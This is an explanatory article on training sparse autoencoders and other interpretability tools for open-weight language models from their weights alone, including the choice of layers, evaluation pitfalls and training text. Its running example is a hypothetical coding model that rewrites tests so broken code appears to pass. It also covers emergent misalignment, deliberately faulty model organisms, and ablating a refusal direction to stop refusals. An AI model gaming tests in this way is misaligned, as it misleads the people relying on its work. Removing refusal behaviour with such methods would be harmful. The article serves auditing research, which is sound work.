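# Building interpretability tools for a language model from its weights alone

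## What can be seen inside a model by someone who holds only its weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Interpretability researchers study those numbers, and the intermediate results the model computes with them, to find out how the model arrives at its outputs. For Claude and GPT, only the developer can do this, because customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

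Other developers publish their weights. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight. Pythia and OLMo, from the non-profit groups EleutherAI and Ai2, are open source. Few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider, meaning a person or group that did not train the model and has none of its developer's private records, therefore usually has the finished weights but only a rough account of how they were produced.

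### From text to activations

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps:

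h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is an activation, the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, such as the name a pronoun refers to. The MLP, or feed-forward step, processes each token separately, and researchers associate it with recalling facts. Because both steps only add to the running list, people call that list the residual stream. The activation at any layer equals the starting list plus everything the earlier steps added (leaving aside some rescaling), so an investigator can examine how much each step contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

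The neurons are in the MLP, which computes W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each neuron has one row of the weight matrix W₁, which measures how closely the activation h matches some pattern. In the original design, the function σ sets negative results to zero. The neuron then adds the matching column of W₂ to the residual stream, scaled by the output of σ.

The largest models use a mixture of experts, which splits the MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and has a router pick a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which each token uses 49 billion, and 61 layers with a hidden size of 7,168. Every layer has 384 experts, from which the router chooses six, plus one that always runs. Each expert has 3,072 neurons, so the whole model has about 72 million, of which only about 1.3 million run for any given token.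 An outsider who records the model on the wrong text may rarely see some experts run.

Some newer models also use more complicated designs than a simple running sum. DeepSeek V4 widens the residual stream fourfold into parallel lists that mix between layers, although each layer still reads a single blend of 7,168 numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 goes further with a scheme called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer in this scheme as taking an average of the earlier layers' outputs, weighted in proportions that differ from layer to layer. Tools built for a plain residual stream need some rethinking for these models, starting with where to record. Nothing becomes inaccessible, because the published weights define these steps too.

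### Recording and changing what the model computes

Anyone who runs the model has all of these intermediate results in the memory of their own machines. They can copy any activation, on any text, and overwrite it before the next layer uses it. For each token, the inputs to V4-Pro's layers alone contain about 437,000 numbers. These numbers are measured directly, because running the same weights on the same text gives an outsider the activations the developer would get, apart from small differences in rounding.

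Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built interpretability tools for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) introduced the model's family with a version that has one trillion weights, 32 billion of them active per token. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the engineers saved one layer's activations on three billion tokens and used them to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations that often matches a concept people can name. The engineers then turned features up and down while the model was reasoning, which changed the course of its chain of thought. Adding a direction in this way is called steering, and removing one to see what depended on it is called ablation. Customers who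 can reach a model only through its developer's servers normally can't do either.

### What the outsider lacks

The weights record the result of training and very little of its history. Five things stay with the developer:

- The training data. With them an investigator could look for the documents that taught the model a behaviour, and could build tools on the same kind of text the model learned from. DeepSeek-AI describes the 33 trillion tokens behind V4-Pro only by category, such as web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.
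- The training logs, which would show what the developer rewarded and when something went wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions repeated instabilities that its engineers traced to extreme values in the expert layers, and an outsider who comes across odd neurons there has no record to check them against.
- Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save along the way. Comparing them would date the appearance of a fault and narrow down its cause.
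- The developer's own SAEs and probes. (A probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen property.) They would save the outsider the work of building tools, or at least give a second opinion on the tools the outsider has built.
- The people who trained the model, who could explain what a strange component is for and which problems they already knew about.

Developers narrow some of these gaps by publishing more than a model's final weights. They often also release the weights from before the final stages of training. On the Kimi blog, Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, and the weights of both are public, so outsiders can compare the model before and after that training. Developers sometimes publish their interpretability tools too. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts such tools, has SAEs from Google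 DeepMind for its Gemma models and from Alibaba for Qwen. Its list of releases includes none from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models are among the largest with public weights.

Besides the weights, a normal release also includes a tokenizer, which converts text into tokens; a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins; code to run the model; and usually a technical report. Moonshot published Kimi K3 with a detailed report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has commands for loading that later model.

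The documentation released with a model's weights helps anyone who wants to study its internals. The model card for *Kimi K3* says that in a conversation of several turns the user must pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, because Moonshot trained it that way. DeepSeek's V4 models use special tokens around their reasoning and a fixed format for calling tools. Someone who had only the weights, for instance from a leak, might have to guess these details, and a wrong guess would put the model in a state it never enters in ordinary use. Accurate recordings of its internal activity could then mislead them about how the model normally works. Almost all the published evidence comes from well-documented releases, so it probably overstates what someone with only the weights could learn.

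### Why the activations are hard to read

Someone who holds the weights can read every number in the model without knowing what any of them means. No operation singles out individual positions in the residual stream's list of numbers, so the 4,000th number need not represent anything by itself. Neurons are a more natural unit, because σ acts on each one separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become strongly active for several seemingly unrelated concepts.

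The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It builds on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Projecting the activation onto φ₁ measures the strength of concept 1. If all the directions were perpendicular to each other, the result would be exactly α₁, but a space of 7,168 dimensions can hold only 7,168 such directions. With more concepts than that, the directions must overlap slightly, so every other active concept adds a small error to the measurement.

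The errors can be small. Two directions picked at random in 7,168 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.012, on a scale where 1 means identical. If fifty other concepts are active at equal strength, their errors partly cancel and come to about 8% of the signal. If some seven thousand are active at once, the error is as large as the signal. In this calculation, the error depends on how many concepts are active together, not how many the model has stored. So a model could store a very large number of concepts as long as only a few are active on each token. SAEs assume that models do this, and look for a large dictionary with few entries in use at a time.

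Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons mixed concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and they note that SAE-like methods can find readable features where there is no superposition. A dictionary of readable features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses those features, and researchers disagree about how much the superposition hypothesis explains.

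### Who the outsiders are, and which models they can study

The outsiders are a mixed group. The releases on Neuronpedia include SAEs for Llama models from Goodfire, EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. OpenMOSS also released SAEs for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Individual researchers contribute a good deal too: Andy Arditi released SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and David Chanin for several Qwen and Gemma models. People at AI companies also count as outsiders when they study a model another company trained, as do fellows on the research programmes those companies fund.

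People who work from weights alone can study models close to the best on the market. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the gap to the real frontier is probably larger.

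Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. The largest model in Neuronpedia's catalogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 284 billion. The next largest, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion, a fortieth as many as K3.1 Pro, and most of the others have 32 billion or fewer. Outsiders have therefore learned much of what they know about their tools from models far smaller than the ones people would most like to inspect, though Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking is an exception.

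### Three tests of an explanation

Suppose a coding model sometimes rewrites the tests it should pass, so that broken code appears to work. An outsider trains an SAE and claims to have found a feature that explains the cheating. That claim could mean at least three things, each requiring more of the tool than the one before.

The weakest link between a feature and a fault is that the feature is active when the fault occurs. This is easy to check, but it is also easy to read too much into. A feature that is active when the model dishonestly edits tests may be active whenever the model opens a test file, so its activity needs to be compared with sessions in which the model edited tests for good reasons.

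A more demanding test is to ablate the feature and count how often the model still cheats, or to steer with it and look for cheating where there was none. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts the concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. An entry in an SAE's dictionary does not automatically meet either condition. Even a successful intervention has limits. Researchers found a single direction that makes a model refuse more or less often, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may represent refusal in other ways as well. Steering hard enough along some direction might also cause cheating through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The intervention must leave the model's other abilities intact, because an ablation that stops the model from writing code would stop it from cheating at code too.

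The hardest test gives an investigator the model and the tools, with no hint of what is wrong, and checks whether the feature leads them to the fault. In the first two tests, somebody already knew about the cheating and looked for features that matched it, and a large enough dictionary will nearly always contain a match. Scoring this test requires that somebody else know the fault, so researchers deliberately train a faulty model, called a model organism. It also requires a comparison with investigators who see only the model's inputs and outputs, because if a fault shows up after ten minutes of conversation, finding it with the SAE does not show that the SAE helped.

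A feature can pass this last test without passing the second. It might help an investigator find the cheating even if it plays no causal role in it. That may be good enough for someone auditing an unfamiliar model, but it is not enough for someone who wants to repair the model.

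## How is a sparse autoencoder trained on someone else's model?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not change the language model. Goodfire's engineers trained theirs on Kimi K2 Thinking, but the same procedure works on small models and modest hardware. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, training a decent SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours on a single A100 graphics card.

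### Choosing a layer and preparing its activations

Most SAEs are trained on the activations of one layer, so the trainer first has to choose a layer. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. The researchers wanted a layer late enough to hold many concepts but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Many later studies use a layer near the middle. An outsider looking for an unknown fault can't tell in advance which layer will show it most clearly, so they may need SAEs at several depths.

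The trainer then runs text through the model and records one activation per token. Choosing the text is a separate problem when the training data are missing. SAELens can collect activations during training, keeping a buffer of new ones and mixing them into batches. It can also save them all to disk first, which takes a lot of space but makes repeated experiments much faster.

Before training, the activations need centring and scaling. Centring usually means subtracting the average activation, so that the dictionary doesn't use features to represent what all tokens have in common. Gao and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of each activation's entries, then scaled every activation to length 1. Scaling matters because training minimises squared error, and an activation a hundred times longer than the others can contribute ten thousand times the error. Some trainers also discard unusually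 large activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the token that marks the start of a text and any activation more than ten times the reference size.

### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z with one number per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

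z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Trainers usually keep these columns at length 1, so that each number in z measures how strongly its feature is present. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of the numbers in z to zero, and SAEs differ mainly in how σ does this.

In the classic version, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

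L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty limits the number of active features. Without such a limit, an SAE with twice as many features as dimensions could rebuild every activation perfectly by using one feature for each dimension's positive values and another for its negative values, and we would learn nothing from the features.

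### A toy example with four sparsity rules

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and offsets of zero. The model produces the activation h = (3, 4), which equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. A good SAE should choose 5d₃, because it needs only one feature.

If the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, each feature's score is the projection of h onto that feature's direction. Here the scores are 3, 4 and 5. A plain ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8), twice the correct (3, 4), because the features overlap and parts of h are counted more than once.

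The L1 penalty favours 5d₃, since 5 is less than 3 + 4. It also makes the best solution understate how strongly the feature is present. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 gives an error of 0 and a penalty of 5, for a total of 5, while a strength of 4.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a total of 4.75. The trainer also has to find λ by trial and error, since nobody knows beforehand how many active features a given value will leave.

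TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, it returns 5d₃, which is exact. The loss needs no penalty term. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity. But TopK uses the same number of features for every token, whether the token is a comma or part of a key step in a proof.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed this by keeping the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens. If a second token has activation (1, 0), its scores are 1, 0 and 0.6. With k = 1, the batch keeps two scores, and the largest are 5 and 4, both from the first token. The second token therefore gets no features, and the first is reconstructed as (3, 8) instead of (3, 4). Training corrects this by making the encoder weights differ from the decoder weights. With encoder weights of (1, −0.75)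 for feature 1 and (−4/3, 1) for feature 2, both features score zero on (3, 4). The two largest scores in the batch are then 5 and 1, which reconstruct both tokens exactly.

Once the SAE is in use, a token's features shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule after training with a fixed threshold θ, which is the smallest score kept in each batch, averaged over batches. The resulting function, called JumpReLU, leaves scores above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With θ = 4.5 in the toy example, the scores 3 and 4 become zero and the 5 stays 5.

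An SAE can also use JumpReLU from the start. It then learns a separate threshold for each feature, and training penalizes the number of active features instead of their summed strength. This version is harder to train, and Decode Research advises at least two billion tokens for the original form of the penalty. The guide recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes and classifies L1 and TopK as legacy designs.

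### Features that are never active

During training, some features stop activating on any token. Training then no longer updates them, so they stay useless. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for ten million tokens, and found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died when they took no steps to prevent it. They cite an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

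Two changes eliminated most dead features. The encoder started as a copy of the decoder, as in the toy example, and a second loss trained the dead features to predict the error left by the live ones, which gave them corrections to learn from. In the paper's largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, 7% of features were dead. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, Decode Research suggests raising the penalty gradually at the start of training.

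A feature can also look dead because the trainer checked it on the wrong text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of web text through an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, and 15% of the features never activated. On text closer to the model's training data, only 1% never activated.

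### Labelling the rest

The surviving features are numbered directions without names. Nobody can inspect millions of them by hand, so a language model labels them. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline that does this. It records where each feature is active across ten million tokens, then gives an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty 32-token snippets with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer outputs a short description of the feature, such as "percent symbols after numbers".

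The choice of snippets affects the label. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer tends to write a crisp label that doesn't cover the feature's weaker activity, while examples from the whole range sometimes lead to a label too vague to be useful. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" could score well on it, because many scoring methods barely lower the score of a label that covers too much.

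A label's score measures how well a second language model can predict the feature's activity from the label alone, on snippets the explainer didn't see. In detection, the model picks out which snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. In simulation, the oldest and most compute-intensive method, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual values. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

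A feature's score depends heavily on which example texts happen to be drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored about 250 SAE features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. It measured reliability on a scale where 1 means the differences between features persist completely and values near 0 mean they don't persist at all. When only the example texts changed, and were still drawn from the same collection, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and that of simulation scores was slightly below zero. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no dependable overlap with the ten best on another. This instability didn't show in the average scores, which stayed fairly steady while individual features changed rank.

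Rewording a label mattered much less for detection and simulation, with reliability between 0.82 and 0.93. Fuzzing's reliability was only 0.24 and 0.27 even in this test. These low values are hard to reconcile with its close agreement with human raters, since a noisy score should agree poorly with everything. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the discrepancy. Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking stability before interpreting score differences, and list the minimum pipeline details to report. For an outsider with one interesting feature, the easiest precaution is to score its label on several fresh samples of text.

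### Steering and ablating a feature

Labels describe when a feature is active. To find out what it does, the trainer has to steer with it or ablate it. In steering, the activation h becomes

h_steered = h + α·m·v

Here v is the feature's direction, m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its largest recorded strength, and α sets the size of the intervention relative to m. Ablation sets the feature's entry in z to zero, passes the altered reconstruction to the next layer, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The right baseline is the model running on the unaltered reconstruction, because inserting any SAE harms prediction somewhat even without ablation.

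In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of an SAE's labels only weakly predicted how well it steered. They trained 90 SAEs on three models of 2 to 9 billion weights, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity, and steered with a sample of 100 features from each SAE. A language model judged whether the output showed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a failure on any one of these lowered the whole score. The rank correlation between label quality and steering was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs.

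They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by 52.5% over the previous best selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation with label quality disappeared.

Part of the reason may be that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. A search through labels could easily miss such a feature. They propose also labelling features from the text the model writes when steered with them, and scoring how well each label matches that text.

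### A different seed gives a different dictionary

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its starting weights, which suggests that training does not simply uncover features already in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) On Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each. On Pythia-160M, 42% were shared between SAEs with 32,768 features each, and even across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in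 no other.

Many of these orphans had good labels. One was active on definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, and its label scored 0.91 on detection. Its nearest partner in the other run was active on punctuation and short connecting words. A single run therefore misses concepts that another would find, so if one dictionary has no "cheating on tests" feature, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

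Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in a new run, which averaged about 75%. The higher figure is probably due in part to the smaller model and dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

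Removing the stable features, which nearly always reappeared across seeds, damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. That ratio was chosen to compensate for how rarely the unstable features are active. Labels for the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. The unstable features still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide that region into different features.

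Gerasimov and colleagues' remedy is to pool the features of several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement between runs to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in one pass. They replace it with an optimisation that finds the best strengths for each activation separately. Across two vision and two language models, the dictionaries of different runs agreed 17.6% more than the average for six kinds of SAE, and the feature strengths agreed 35.9% more. The method is slower because the optimisation takes many steps for every activation.

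### A few enormous activations

In many language models, a handful of tokens, often including the first one in the text, have activations far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined how these tokens affect SAEs in ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features at the middle layer of each model, on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, usually with five seeds. At those layers, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

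A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct such a direction in more than one way. Suppose that PC1 is (1, 0) and a token's activation is (10, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 reconstructs it exactly. Two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, also do, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so within that limit both solutions are equally good, and each training seed produces a different set of features. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), an activation the model never produced, so the model's predictions get worse and the feature looks very important.

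Rankings by ablation damage therefore put the least reproducible features at the top. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-70B, where 62% of the top 50 had no match, but that share was still higher than in its whole dictionary. The two Gemma models, where PC1 dominates least, did not have the problem.

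PC1 also flatters the reconstruction score. If w₁ is its share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained, a problem that a trainer who checked only the total would miss.

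Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an SAE that already exists, they leave features even slightly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking, which excludes at most 4% of the features and works about as well. Adding a penalty on feature strengths also helped, raising the GPT-2 figure from 6.4% to 94.9% with hardly any loss of accuracy. The old ReLU design already includes such a penalty (L1), and its top features matched 95% to 100% of the time in all eight models where they tried it. It seems premature to call that design obsolete if the goal is to find important features that reappear in a second run.

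None of this eliminates seed dependence in general. Even with PC1 removed, only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary matched across seeds. Steering gains also varied by model. In a test of switching a model between "is" and "are" without side effects, features from the corrected ranking raised success from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B but only to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong SAE

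A trainer who wants to compare two SAEs will probably use SAEBench, the standard suite of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, examined whether each score stays the same when the test is repeated on the same SAE, improves as an SAE trains, and tracks the truth on artificial data with known features.

Two of the tests did badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as a profession classifier trained on examples in which every doctor is a man. It then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

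Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. When the tests ablated 500 features, the TPP and SCR scores both fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. For the artificial data, Chanin defined 16,384 true features and trained 35 SAEs to recover them. At the usual setting of ten ablated features, TPP had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but 11 of the trained SAEs still scored higher on it than a perfect SAE built from the true features. With 500 ablated features, SCR's correlation was −0.64.

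Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The most reliable test in the suite was sae-probes, which checks whether a few features are enough to classify texts. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original five, and repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.2%. But even sae-probes had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants with any confidence. Four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. For the rest of the suite, Chanin suggests more datasets, better-tuned classifiers and fewer random choices. Until those changes are made, a small improvement from one training run is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

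### What a good reconstruction score shows

Reconstruction quality is the steadiest measurement a trainer has, but a good score shows only that the features together preserve most of the variation in the activations on the test text. Feeding the reconstructed activations back into the model is more useful because it shows whether the later layers can still work with them.

Even that result depends on how it is measured. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the performance the model loses when the activation is set to zero. But zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

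The score is very weak evidence that individual features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own feature, reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, and reveal no structure. Real SAEs have a milder form of the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features closely matched features in that SAE. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

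Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained only the other half. The model's predictions were only modestly worse than with a fully trained SAE. Classifiers using five features at a time scored 3% to 8% lower with the frozen versions than with the fully trained one. Random directions can therefore score fairly well if the rest of the SAE is trained to use them.

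A poor reconstruction score means that the dictionary is missing something, but a good score doesn't rule out an important gap, because it averages over all tokens. If a coding model cheats on one token in a million, an SAE could lose every trace of the cheating and its score would barely change.

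## Which text should be run through the model when its training data are missing?

An SAE learns from the model's recorded activations, which depend on the text run through the model. If nothing in that text leads a coding model to cheat on its tests, the recordings contain no trace of cheating, and the SAE can't learn a feature for it. Outsiders who lack the training data have instead tried public web text, logs of people's conversations with chatbots, and text the model writes itself.

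### Why rare concepts get no feature

A concept can appear in the text and still get no feature. Training minimises the average error over all tokens, so the benefit of giving concept i its own feature is roughly

benefit ≈ pᵢ × eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which the concept is present, and eᵢ is the squared error that the feature removes each time. If the model has more concepts than the dictionary has features, training tends to favour the concepts with the highest benefit. A concept present on one token in a million has the same benefit as one present on one token in a thousand only if its feature removes a thousand times as much error per appearance.

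Making the dictionary larger doesn't necessarily help, because a common concept can use up several features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with SAEs trained on points around a circle, which stands in for a concept that varies continuously, such as the time of year. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into progressively finer arcs.

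A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the SAE rebuilds each point from the nearest feature. The average squared error is about 0.050 with eight evenly spaced features and about 0.006 with 24, so each of the 16 extra features removes about 0.0028 on average. If the circle is present on 1% of tokens, each extra feature reduces the total error about 28 times as much as a feature for an equally strong concept that is present on one token in a million.

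The trainer can try to correct for this by choosing which activations to keep. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, which should favour unusual ones. Feature labels scored higher with the second method in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse, and the method tended to pick unusually large activations, which can cause other problems. Neither method can add concepts that are missing from the text.

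### Web text misses refusal

The clearest evidence that the choice of text matters comes from a study of refusal, *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which used a very small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They averaged the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the direction that makes a model refuse more or less often, and a good SAE should represent it.

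One study compared two SAEs trained on the same layer with the same settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mainly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

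The chat SAE's best feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web-text SAE's closest match was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm in general. Ablating the chat feature also stopped refusals better than ablating the web-text feature, and slightly better than ablating the refusal direction.

Kissane and colleagues suspect that the web-text SAE missed refusal because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests to an assistant. They cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that whether a dictionary represents a concept depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training text. The problem was hard to see in the usual scores. On chat text, the web-text SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%, and a gap that small doesn't suggest that only the chat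 SAE found refusal.

The text used to train the SAEs mattered more than the version of the model. Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version from before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations represented the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. The study covers only one small model, with one SAE per condition, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

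Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the datasets Goodfire tried, LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the most effective features for chat. Goodfire conjectures that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text doesn't contain. The content of the conversations seems to matter too, because Kissane and colleagues wrapped their web text in the same chat format and still got a poor refusal feature.

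When Goodfire combined several chat sources with web text, the features became more diverse, but far more of them were dead or almost never active. The engineers also had the impression that the readable features worked less well for steering. They suggest that with a fixed amount of text, greater variety leaves fewer examples for each feature. A broad mix therefore probably needs more text than a narrow one to reach the same quality.

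### Four mixes compared on one model

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the choice of text on a problem closer to an audit. Its target was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. The project compared four SAEs at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on:

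- text from the Pile only
- chat logs only
- 70% Pile text and 30% chat logs
- the same mixture plus about 0.5% misalignment examples, which were insecure code and bad medical advice

To score them, the project fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice and measured how its average activation changed. It then tested whether steering with the features closest in direction to that change made the model choose unethical answers to multiple-choice questions.

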